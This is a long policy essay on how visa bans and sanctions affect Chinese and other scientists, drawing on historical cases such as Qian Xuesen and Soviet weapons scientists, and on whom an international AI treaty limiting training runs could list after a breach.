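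The researchers separately examined people already working in the United States. Compared with similar colleagues, ethnically Chinese scientists published 8% to 11% less after 2016 and were 10% more likely to stop publishing, which amounts to about 1,858 extra departures from published research. Publication records don't show whether these scientists joined companies that keep their work private, retired, or moved to classified work in China.

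Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline in enrolment more to perceived hostility than to formal rules. The decline began in 2016, two years before the first major restrictions on Chinese students and scientists, and refusal rates for student visas did not jump that year. It also affected ethnically Chinese students educated outside China. Applications from Chinese nationals fell sharply at a university in a Republican-leaning state but not at one in a Democratic-leaning state, although a comparison of two universities is weak evidence.

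If this explanation is right, a restriction can affect many more people than it names. Listing five engineers for theft, for example, might frighten thousands of others who share their nationality. But the doctoral data end in 2019, so they can't show what happened after the United States began refusing visas to graduates of particular universities in 2020. A visa refusal is harder to ignore than a hostile speech, and it may send people to different places.

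### Fear among Chinese scientists in America

Between December 2021 and March 2022, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities about their fears. By then the Justice Department had spent three years on the China Initiative. The programme was meant to stop economic espionage, but it often pursued academics over undeclared ties to Chinese institutions. Prosecutors had charged Gang Chen, a prominent engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dropped the case a year later.

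In the survey, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Junior staff and people with federal grants were more likely than others to consider moving abroad. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

The survey probably overstates the fear. The researchers had no list of all Chinese-origin scientists to sample from at random, and they warn that people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. The question about leaving also covered any destination, so the 61% includes people thinking of Canada or Singapore. It doesn't measure how many people moved or joined a state project.

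Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China. Among junior researchers, the yearly number of returns had reached four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, the year the China Initiative began. By 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. Fear of the initiative may explain some of the rise after 2018, but most of the growth came before then, as Chinese universities became richer and better.

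Returning to China is also normal. About 84% of the Chinese who had finished studies abroad by 2017 had gone home, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019). But of the Chinese citizens who earned science or engineering doctorates in the United States in 2005, 90% were still there ten years later. A ban on graduate students therefore affects people who, in the past, were very likely to stay in the United States if they completed a doctorate there.

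Song-Chun Zhu, a well-known AI researcher who returned to China, directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now leads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. No sanction or visa ban forced him to leave, and the chance to lead a major institute at one of China's best universities was attractive in itself. When Zhu announced his plans to return, an article on Chinese social media nonetheless thanked Donald Trump for sending such people back.

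### Qian Xuesen

Qian, whose name is often spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, is the most famous scientist the United States lost in this way. The journalist Iris Chang tells his story in *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995). He arrived from China in 1935 on a scholarship, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he advised the American military on rockets. In 1949 he became a professor at Caltech and applied for American citizenship.

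In June 1950 the US government withdrew Qian's security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his research, and he decided to go to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated. He spent five years under surveillance in Los Angeles, until the United States allowed him to go in 1955 during talks with China over detained citizens.

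The following year, China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960, and in 1966 it tested a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, a senior US Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the United States, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Qian's case shows that displacement can happen and that one displaced person can greatly help a weapons programme. He had taken a permanent post and applied for citizenship just before the accusation, so he probably would have stayed in the United States. China also had no private rocket industry at the time that could have hired him.

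But a single case can't show how often this happens. Qian is famous because of what he did after losing his clearance, so his case is better known than those of Chinese scientists who lost theirs and stayed to teach in the United States. Other leading figures in the Chinese programme went home without any such pressure. The physicist Deng Jiaxian left for China within days of receiving his doctorate from Purdue University in 1950, and later led the design of China's nuclear weapons. Tang, Cao and colleagues report in *Decoupling in science and education* that 19 of the 23 scientists behind China's strategic weapons had studied or worked abroad, ten of them in the United States.

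Supporters of visa bans can use that figure too, because China's programme might have been slower if the United States had never trained the ten. Qian's story is therefore a better argument against mistreating scientists who have already settled than against refusing new students. The United States trained him well, and its later mistreatment of him gave him a reason to use that training elsewhere.

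China also needed Qian much more than it needs any one AI researcher today. In 1955 hardly anyone else in China could organise a missile programme, whereas thousands of people there can now train large models, so each additional one makes less difference.

### A choice between citizenship and a job

The US-person rule of October 2022 made some American citizens and green card holders choose between their legal status and their work. It requires a licence to support Chinese factories that make advanced memory chips or processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre level or below. The rule took effect within five days.

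Many of the people affected were born in China or Taiwan, trained in Silicon Valley and then recruited by Chinese firms. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. Those affected could apply for a licence, resign, move to work that the rule did not cover or give up their American status.

Americans who worked for suppliers based outside China had the easiest choice, because they could keep their jobs and lose only some customers. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, China's main producer of flash memory. A year later, the Commerce Department exempted Americans employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or allied countries, so the rule then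 applied mainly to those working for Chinese companies.

Staff at Chinese companies had more to lose. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American engineers to stop work on product development. Both companies acted before their employees had much time to decide. Chinese firms that still depended on American parts had good reason to be careful.

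Others changed their citizenship. The best-known is Gerald Yin, who spent two decades in Silicon Valley before founding the Shanghai toolmaker AMEC in 2004. The South China Morning Post reported in April 2025 that AMEC's latest annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen, although earlier ones had listed him as American. China does not recognise dual nationality. Yin has not publicly explained his decision, and at 81 he may have had personal reasons, but he would almost certainly have worried about the rule if he had kept running AMEC as an American.

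Yin's choice makes sense because he had a large stake in a company he had built and little need for another job in California. A 35-year-old engineer with children at an American school would weigh the choice differently. There is no full count of people who left, stayed or gave up their status, and green card holders are especially hard to trace because they can surrender a card without anyone outside the company noticing.

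The rule removed some experienced people from Chinese chip factories, at least for a while, which is the opposite of pushing them into state projects. But for those who gave up American citizenship, it removed a lasting tie to the United States and made their future depend more on China. AMEC's main shareholders include state funds, but Yin had already worked there for 18 years when the rule appeared, so the rule didn't push him into the company, though it may have made it harder for him to leave.

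### Where top Chinese AI researchers work

Most Chinese AI researchers in one study stayed in the United States, although some famous ones have returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 people who had studied at Chinese universities, had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference and were at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

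This is close to the usual stay rate for Chinese people with American doctorates, despite the China Initiative, the pandemic and years of political tension. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true rate of return could be between about 5% and 18%. The study also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as working at an American institution.

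The ten who went to China did not obviously go into state projects. Five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups and two took senior jobs at large technology companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The US government later accused Moonshot of copying an American model, so researchers who return to private companies can worry US officials as much as those who join state laboratories.

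However, fewer new researchers may be arriving. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. The share who had studied at Chinese universities rose from 29% to nearly half.

This is weak evidence of a flow of talent back to China, because the share of authors at American institutions who had Chinese first degrees also rose, from 27% to 38% (the second figure is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). Multiplying these percentages by the American share of all authors gives Chinese-educated researchers in the United States about 16% of the conference's authors in both 2019 and 2022. Nearly all the growth came from researchers in China.

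Some displacement may still have occurred, since the number in the United States might have grown too without the visa ban and the pandemic. The 2022 sample is also too early to show much effect from a ban that began in June 2020, because a student refused a visa that year would have had little time to become a leading researcher. But the main change was the growth of a large AI industry in China, which gave graduates good jobs at home that had barely existed ten years earlier.

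In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year. A visa ban can't deprive people of foreign training they never wanted, but the career records don't show how many of those who stayed in China had applied abroad and been turned down.

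DeepSeek is also a private company, founded with hedge fund money. If a graduate of a banned university joined it after losing a place at Stanford, the ban would have strengthened Chinese AI without pushing anyone into a state project. This may be the more likely result in AI, because private companies pay well and do much of the most advanced work, whereas nuclear physicists in Iran and North Korea have no such private employers.

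State institutes attract people with foreign experience, but not because of sanctions. The Washington Times (2025) reported in February on a survey of Chinese AI leaders that included Wang Zhongyuan, who leads the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and previously worked at Facebook and at Microsoft's research arm in Asia. The United States had sanctioned none of the people in the survey and only one of its ten state-backed institutions. Any estimate of how many researchers sanctions push into state projects has to account for people like Wang, who take such jobs without being sanctioned.

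### When the home state controls who can leave

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by its own AI researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that important staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the people affected include founders, researchers and executives, and the restrictions depend on how important their work is.

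In September the controls reportedly extended to some families, with certain AI and chip executives needing approval even for a short trip by a spouse or child. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, notes that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. China had previously used such controls mostly on executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

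A broader law that took effect on September 15, 2026 allows China to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that may threaten industrial or technological security. People who commit illegal acts abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that terms like these "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes widespread worry among ordinary Chinese people on social media before the law took effect.

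A foreign visa ban matters less to someone who can't leave their country. Suppose a researcher would value a career abroad at $2 million but has only a 10% chance of getting permission to emigrate. The expected value of that career is $200,000, which is the most a foreign government can take away. The researcher in the earlier example, who was offered work on stolen chip designs, was also promised $200,000 in compensation, so the threat of a listing would no longer deter them.

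An American visa ban can't push researchers into state projects if the Chinese government had already barred them from leaving. If a senior engineer at Alibaba moves to a military project in 2027, China's travel controls are a more likely cause than the visa ban.

China's exit controls apply to a small group of senior people, though. Most graduate students can still leave, and they are the people the American ban on certain universities keeps out. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's September report, says that the controls may lead ambitious researchers to go abroad early, before they become important enough to restrict. The best time to recruit them is therefore when they finish their first degree. A Harbin Institute of Technology graduate cannot go to the United States at that point, and China may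 no longer let the person leave once they are well known.

The Chinese controls, which include asking top AI researchers for their travel plans, are also evidence that Beijing fears losing them. Its concern grew after the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion, a deal that China later forced Meta to undo. If officials in Beijing are right to worry, Chinese AI projects could lose more researchers if foreign careers stay open than if they are closed off.

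But requiring permission to travel is also a way to protect secrets. A researcher with no plan to emigrate might still reveal how a model was trained during a one-week trip, and Chinese officials may care more about such leaks than about losing staff. The reports contain no information on how often officials refuse trips.

### Offering jobs to Soviet weapons scientists

Western governments faced a related problem when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Thousands of weapons scientists suddenly lost most of their income, and Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea might have hired them. The United States and its allies offered some of the scientists visas and paid many more to stay at home and do civilian research, rather than threatening them with sanctions.

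The visas came from the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992. Pronskikh (2026) explains in *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* that the act treated the scientists as people of "exceptional ability" and let them immigrate without a job offer. It originally allowed 750 visas, not counting family members. Applicants needed expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, so they did not need to have built weapons. The programme lapsed in 1996, returned briefly in the next decade and ended in 2006.

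A visa alone did not guarantee a good career. Pronskikh argues that scientists who came in the early 1990s often got prestigious posts because they knew methods that American laboratories lacked. By 2000 American scientists had learned much of what the newcomers knew, and similar scientists who came did less well. He describes a group of Russian-speaking specialists at an American physics laboratory who had secure jobs but were on a technical career track with little independence. He had observed a laboratory of this kind himself, so the example is detailed but may not be typical.

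The number of weapons scientists who emigrated is uncertain. Pronskikh cites estimates that about 15,000 researchers of all kinds left the former Soviet Union over two decades, including two to three thousand in particle and nuclear physics. No complete register exists of what they did afterwards. Many would surely have moved to the West without a special law.

The payments reached far more people. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 with American, European, Japanese and Russian support, and over the years it funded tens of thousands of scientists. The US Department of Energy ran its own programme, which paid for projects at former weapons institutes. Some of the work was joint research. Scientists at VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, produced a record magnetic field in experiments with foreign researchers.

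The best evidence on whether this worked is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, which Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005 as *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Those who wanted to emigrate generally preferred Western countries, which suggests that many would have taken a Western job given the choice.

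A scientist who tells a survey that he would consider working in Iran may never go there. Grant winners may also have been better scientists or friendlier to the West to begin with, although Ball and Gerber could adjust for some differences. The feared mass movement of scientists to hostile states did not happen, though a few may have gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. According to one government, he had spent much of his career in a nuclear weapons programme. He was officially in Iran to help make tiny industrial diamonds, but the agency had strong indications that Iran used his knowledge of explosives.

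Some of the money meant to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from leaving went to other people. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 97 of the Energy Department's projects. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and about 15% were too young to have worked on the Soviet programmes. The auditors also heard that the payments were helping Russian institutes recruit young staff, which helped to strengthen the institutes that employed the weapons scientists.

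Even so, the offers dealt with displacement more directly than a restriction can, since they gave people an alternative to the work that Western governments feared. Doing the same in AI would be harder. A physicist in the former Soviet Union might have earned a few dollars a month in 1993, whereas a good AI researcher in Beijing is well paid and can choose among several private companies. Russia also let most of its scientists leave in the 1990s, while China now requires some of its best AI staff to ask permission before leaving the country.

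An offer to younger researchers would face fewer obstacles. A country could waive the job offer requirement, as the 1992 act did, and give AI graduates residence permits after checking each applicant for ties to weapons work. Some would later go home with what they had learned, but if 87% stayed, as in the sample of NeurIPS authors, the host country would keep nearly seven researchers for every one who left.

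## Whom could an international AI agreement list, and at what cost?

If a treaty limited the size of training runs, the best candidates for listing after a breach would be the executive who approved the run and the broker who supplied the chips. Listing ordinary engineers would be much harder to justify, because few would know the run was illegal and even fewer could stop it. No such treaty exists yet, and none of the main AI commitments of 2026 provides for penalties on individuals.

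### The commitments of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their most advanced models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then test the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

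The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The signatories include Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The accord sets no penalty for these executives, whom a stricter agreement might hold responsible for a breach.

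The Paris Call followed on November 9. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories were nine national leaders, including those of France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. The declaration makes everyone in the industry accountable "based on their role", and developers promise to build ways to shut down their models. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. That wording suggests compensation for victims. The text contains no fines, visa bans or asset freezes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement.

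Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him on holding the "makers" of a technology to account, but does not mention sanctions on the people who work for them.

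A binding agreement would face strong American opposition. In February 2026 the US delegation to a summit in India called for rejecting global AI governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Later that year all G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding American framework that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies.

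### What a draft treaty says about individuals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a draft treaty that goes much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.

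The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Each member country would have to punish researchers and organisations on its territory that broke these rules. The penalties should be proportionate but strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

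Some measures would affect people who had done nothing wrong. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on a restricted subject before the ban, and the coalition could monitor where those researchers now worked. These measures would be status-based, though much milder than a visa ban.

The article on enforcement includes asset restrictions and visa bans, which governments would normally try before cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. It allows action against a "State or other actor", but doesn't specify whether an individual counts as an actor. It sets no standard of evidence for a listing and no procedure for removal. The articles on penalties and enforcement don't mention executives, brokers or investors, although another article bars governments from funding prohibited research or supplying it with chips.

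The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and both would have to approve each surprise inspection. If listings needed the same consensus, either country could block the listing of its own citizens, as it already can with its veto at the UN Security Council. The people easiest to list would therefore come from less powerful countries, even though most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

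### Five people behind one illegal training run

Suppose a company in a member country secretly trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. It uses 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $62 million at the 2025 prices in the draft treaty. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 4,000,000 seconds

or about 46 days. The chief executive approved the run and a research lead designed it. Two hundred engineers worked on it, a broker smuggled in the chips, and a financier paid for them.

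| Candidate | Responsibility | Ease of replacement | Exposure to foreign penalties | Risk of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | High | Moderate | Usually high | Low |
| Research lead | High, if aware of the run's size | Hard to replace | High for someone who wants a career abroad | High |
| Engineer | Usually low | Easy | Varies | Moderate |
| Chip broker | High for the smuggling | Easy | High if paid in dollars | Low |
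| Financier | Depends on what he or she knew | Depends on other sources of money | High for a private investor | Low |

Executives are the strongest candidates for listing because they could have cancelled the training run. They also tend to have shares, homes or customers abroad, so they have more to lose than most of their staff. The company can replace a listed executive, but the successor will know what happened to the last one. The main danger is that foreign investors leave after the listing and the government takes their place, turning a private company into a state project with the executive still in the same job.

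Listing the research lead might slow the company most. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model. But a government that wants its own model has good reason to hire such a person, and a listing that ends the lead's career abroad could make that government the best employer left, as with the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen. A listing makes sense only if there is good evidence that the lead knew about the breach, and it should give a lead who leaves the company a believable way off the list.

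One engineer's refusal would probably not have stopped the run, since 199 others were available. Listing all 200 might stop the next run, but it would also give them a reason to take state jobs. Threatening to list the engineers may be more useful than listing them, provided they know which work is illegal and can refuse it safely.

The broker knowingly broke the rules on chips but may never have heard about the training run. Displacement is a minor concern because the broker has no scientific skill to offer a state laboratory. But listing one broker would achieve little, since others can take over.

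Financiers are the hardest to judge. A fund manager who knowingly paid for smuggled chips shares the blame, unlike a bank that lent money for an ordinary data centre. If an AI agreement let governments list supporters who knew nothing of the offence, as PAIPA does, it could deter investors from funding legal projects. If a government ministry provided the money, there may be no private financier to list.

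If the government ordered the run, the executive may have had little choice, and the engineers even less. Listing the officials who gave the order would better target those responsible, though they may never travel to the countries that list them.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it?

AI companies often publish the names of people who worked on a model. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 to DeepSeek-V3. They used such lists to estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. But the lists reveal little about who was to blame for a particular decision, because someone who cleaned data or wrote tests can appear alongside the person who chose the size of the model.

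An engineer can work out whether a run is legal only with the right information. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 9.5 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who knows both numbers can see that the run is over the limit. An engineer who only prepares the text knows the number of tokens but not the number of parameters.

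The company could also hide the total from its own staff. It might divide the run into five stages of 8 × 10²³ operations and give each stage its own project name and team. Each team would see a run below the limit, and only the few people who knew that all five stages trained the same model would understand that the full run was illegal.

Job titles don't establish who was responsible for a violation. A "head of training" may control the computing budget or may simply carry out a plan that the chief executive has approved. Budget approvals, internal messages, records of who started each job on the chips, and warnings that a manager ignored would be much better evidence.

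The controls in the White House accord could produce this kind of evidence, although that is not their stated purpose. If an internal team reported the size of a run to the board's committee, committee members could hardly claim later that they didn't know. The Paris declaration also commits developers to work on a governance structure with "defined responsibilities". But executives who fear a listing might tell their staff not to put warnings in writing, and companies might stop naming contributors. According to Scher and colleagues, Anthropic and xAI already publish too little for outsiders to count their technical staff.

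Foreign governments would have even more trouble getting evidence. The draft treaty allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, but the researcher's home government may supervise the interview. An engineer is unlikely to describe a secret state project with an official from that state in the room.

The low American standard of proof for a listing, "reason to believe", would put innocent members of a large team at risk. If ten engineers on a team of 200 knew about a breach and a government listed the whole team, 190 of the listings would be mistakes. Some of those 190 might have refused the work if anyone had told them what it was. Such mistakes would also weaken the deterrent for other engineers.

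### Retaliation and lost contact

China objected strongly to the October 2026 sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google, even though they named no individuals. Its commerce ministry called them "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*. It also denied that China's AI progress had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. A month earlier, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to restrict Chinese AI models.

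China has shown that it will list foreign executives. In December 2025, after the United States approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, China sanctioned 20 American defence companies and ten individuals, including Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. China banned the ten from entering the country, froze any property they had there and prohibited Chinese people and organisations from doing business with them.

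China's listing of Luckey probably did him little practical harm, because his American weapons company sells nothing to China. AI and chip companies can have much more to lose there. Elon Musk, who signed the White House accord, also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. Listing Musk could hurt him far more than it hurt Luckey, but it would also endanger Chinese jobs and suppliers, which gives Beijing a reason to hesitate.

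China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows the government to list people who directly or indirectly help write or carry out foreign sanctions against China, and to list their spouses and close relatives. American officials would be obvious targets. An AI company employee who gave the US government evidence against a Chinese engineer might also be listed. Companies would then have to decide whether to let their staff take that risk.

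Researchers have suffered from this kind of exchange before. In March 2021 the European Union sanctioned four Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. China responded the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans and on the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin. The ten included two scholars who studied subjects that Beijing considered hostile.

AI safety research would be similarly vulnerable because it depends on a few personal contacts. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several limits for AI systems, such as not copying themselves without human approval. An American visa ban would keep a listed Chinese scientist from attending a meeting in California, and China could respond by listing an American scientist and barring them from the next one in Beijing.

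It is hard to say how much contact would disappear. A safety researcher could still legally email a listed colleague. Conferences are easier to disrupt, as the NeurIPS boycott showed, but much safety work may continue through informal channels.

A loss of contact would matter most during an emergency. The Paris declaration calls for quick warnings about serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of an AI system. If the person who understands the incident is on a sanctions list, an American company might ask its lawyers before helping. Governments could reduce this problem by issuing a general licence in advance for safety testing and incident reports, so that nobody would have to ask permission.

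### The case for accepting these costs

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a strict international ban. If they are right about the danger, preventing an illegal training run matters much more than some cancelled conferences and a freeze on someone's house. Sanctions are also far less destructive than the military strikes that their draft allows as a last resort. Without listing individuals, a coalition might have to choose between a diplomatic protest and an attack on a data centre.

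An agreement could also make retaliation less likely. The October sanctions rested on American law and on accusations that China rejects. If China had signed a treaty and its own inspectors had confirmed the breach, Beijing would find it harder to describe a listing as an attack on Chinese technology, and might even punish the people involved itself.

Even with such high stakes, a listing would probably come too late to stop the run in the example, which takes 46 days. By the time a government had discovered the run, identified the people responsible and prepared the evidence, the company would probably have a finished model that it could copy and hide. Scher and colleagues stress that development has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. A listing would therefore be useful mainly as a warning to people considering the next run, and it would deter them only if they believed that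 governments would find them.

The drawbacks of listing people are easiest to accept for brokers and executives. Brokers contribute nothing to safety research, so listing them cuts off little useful contact, although China may still retaliate. Listing an executive is more provocative, but the executive made the decision behind the violation. The case for listing researchers is weaker because governments may need their help to understand what the illegal model can do.

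### Prosecution, licences and protection

Prosecution is a fairer way to punish an individual because the government has to prove its case before the punishment begins. In Ding's case, the government failed to convince the judge on half the counts. A court can also treat a research lead and a junior engineer differently, whereas an asset freeze and a visa ban are much the same for everyone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention works largely through national courts. It requires each member to criminalize banned activities, whether they are committed on its territory or by its citizens abroad. An AI treaty could do the same, but a government may refuse to prosecute engineers who broke the rules on its behalf. Listings would then be a fallback for people whom no willing court can reach.

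Licensing would make responsibility clearer before anything goes wrong. The United States already licenses the individuals who operate nuclear reactors. Under the draft treaty, the coalition would have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The coalition could require each application to name one executive and one research lead who vouch for the size of the run. If the run exceeded the limit, investigators would know whom to question first.

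Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic AI skills, so licensing them all would be unworkable. Licensing only the people in charge of large runs might cover a few thousand. A secret project would not apply for licences, but its staff would then be working without them. That would be easier to prove than that they knew the total number of operations, but only if the law made clear when they needed a licence.

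A government can also list the company but not its staff, as the United States did in October. It then doesn't have to decide which engineers knew about the violation. Listing the company may also work better against an AI company than against a trader like Li Fangwei, who needed little more than a new name and bank account to start again. An AI company needs thousands of chips and a building with enough power to run them. Still, innocent employees can lose their jobs because of a freeze, and the executive who approved the run can move to another company with a clean record.

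The remaining option is to help people leave or report a breach. In the Paris declaration, governments promise confidential channels that whistleblowers with reasonable grounds for concern can use without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The draft treaty adds asylum, travel documents and protection for family members. It doesn't provide for payments to informants, because other governments might see these as bribes to their citizens.

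Protecting people who report a breach addresses two weaknesses of listings. It gives an engineer somewhere to go other than a state laboratory, as the visas for Soviet scientists did, and it can bring in evidence about who approved the run. But if the United States refused entry to everyone who had worked for the company, the engineer with the best evidence could not bring it there. The visa ban would need an exception for people who report a breach, and the company's staff would have to know about the exception.

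An offer of asylum also helps only people who can leave their country. China already requires some of its leading AI staff to ask permission to travel, and a government hiding an illegal project would watch the people involved even more closely. A secure way to report violations from inside the country may therefore help more engineers than a visa, at least until inspectors arrive.
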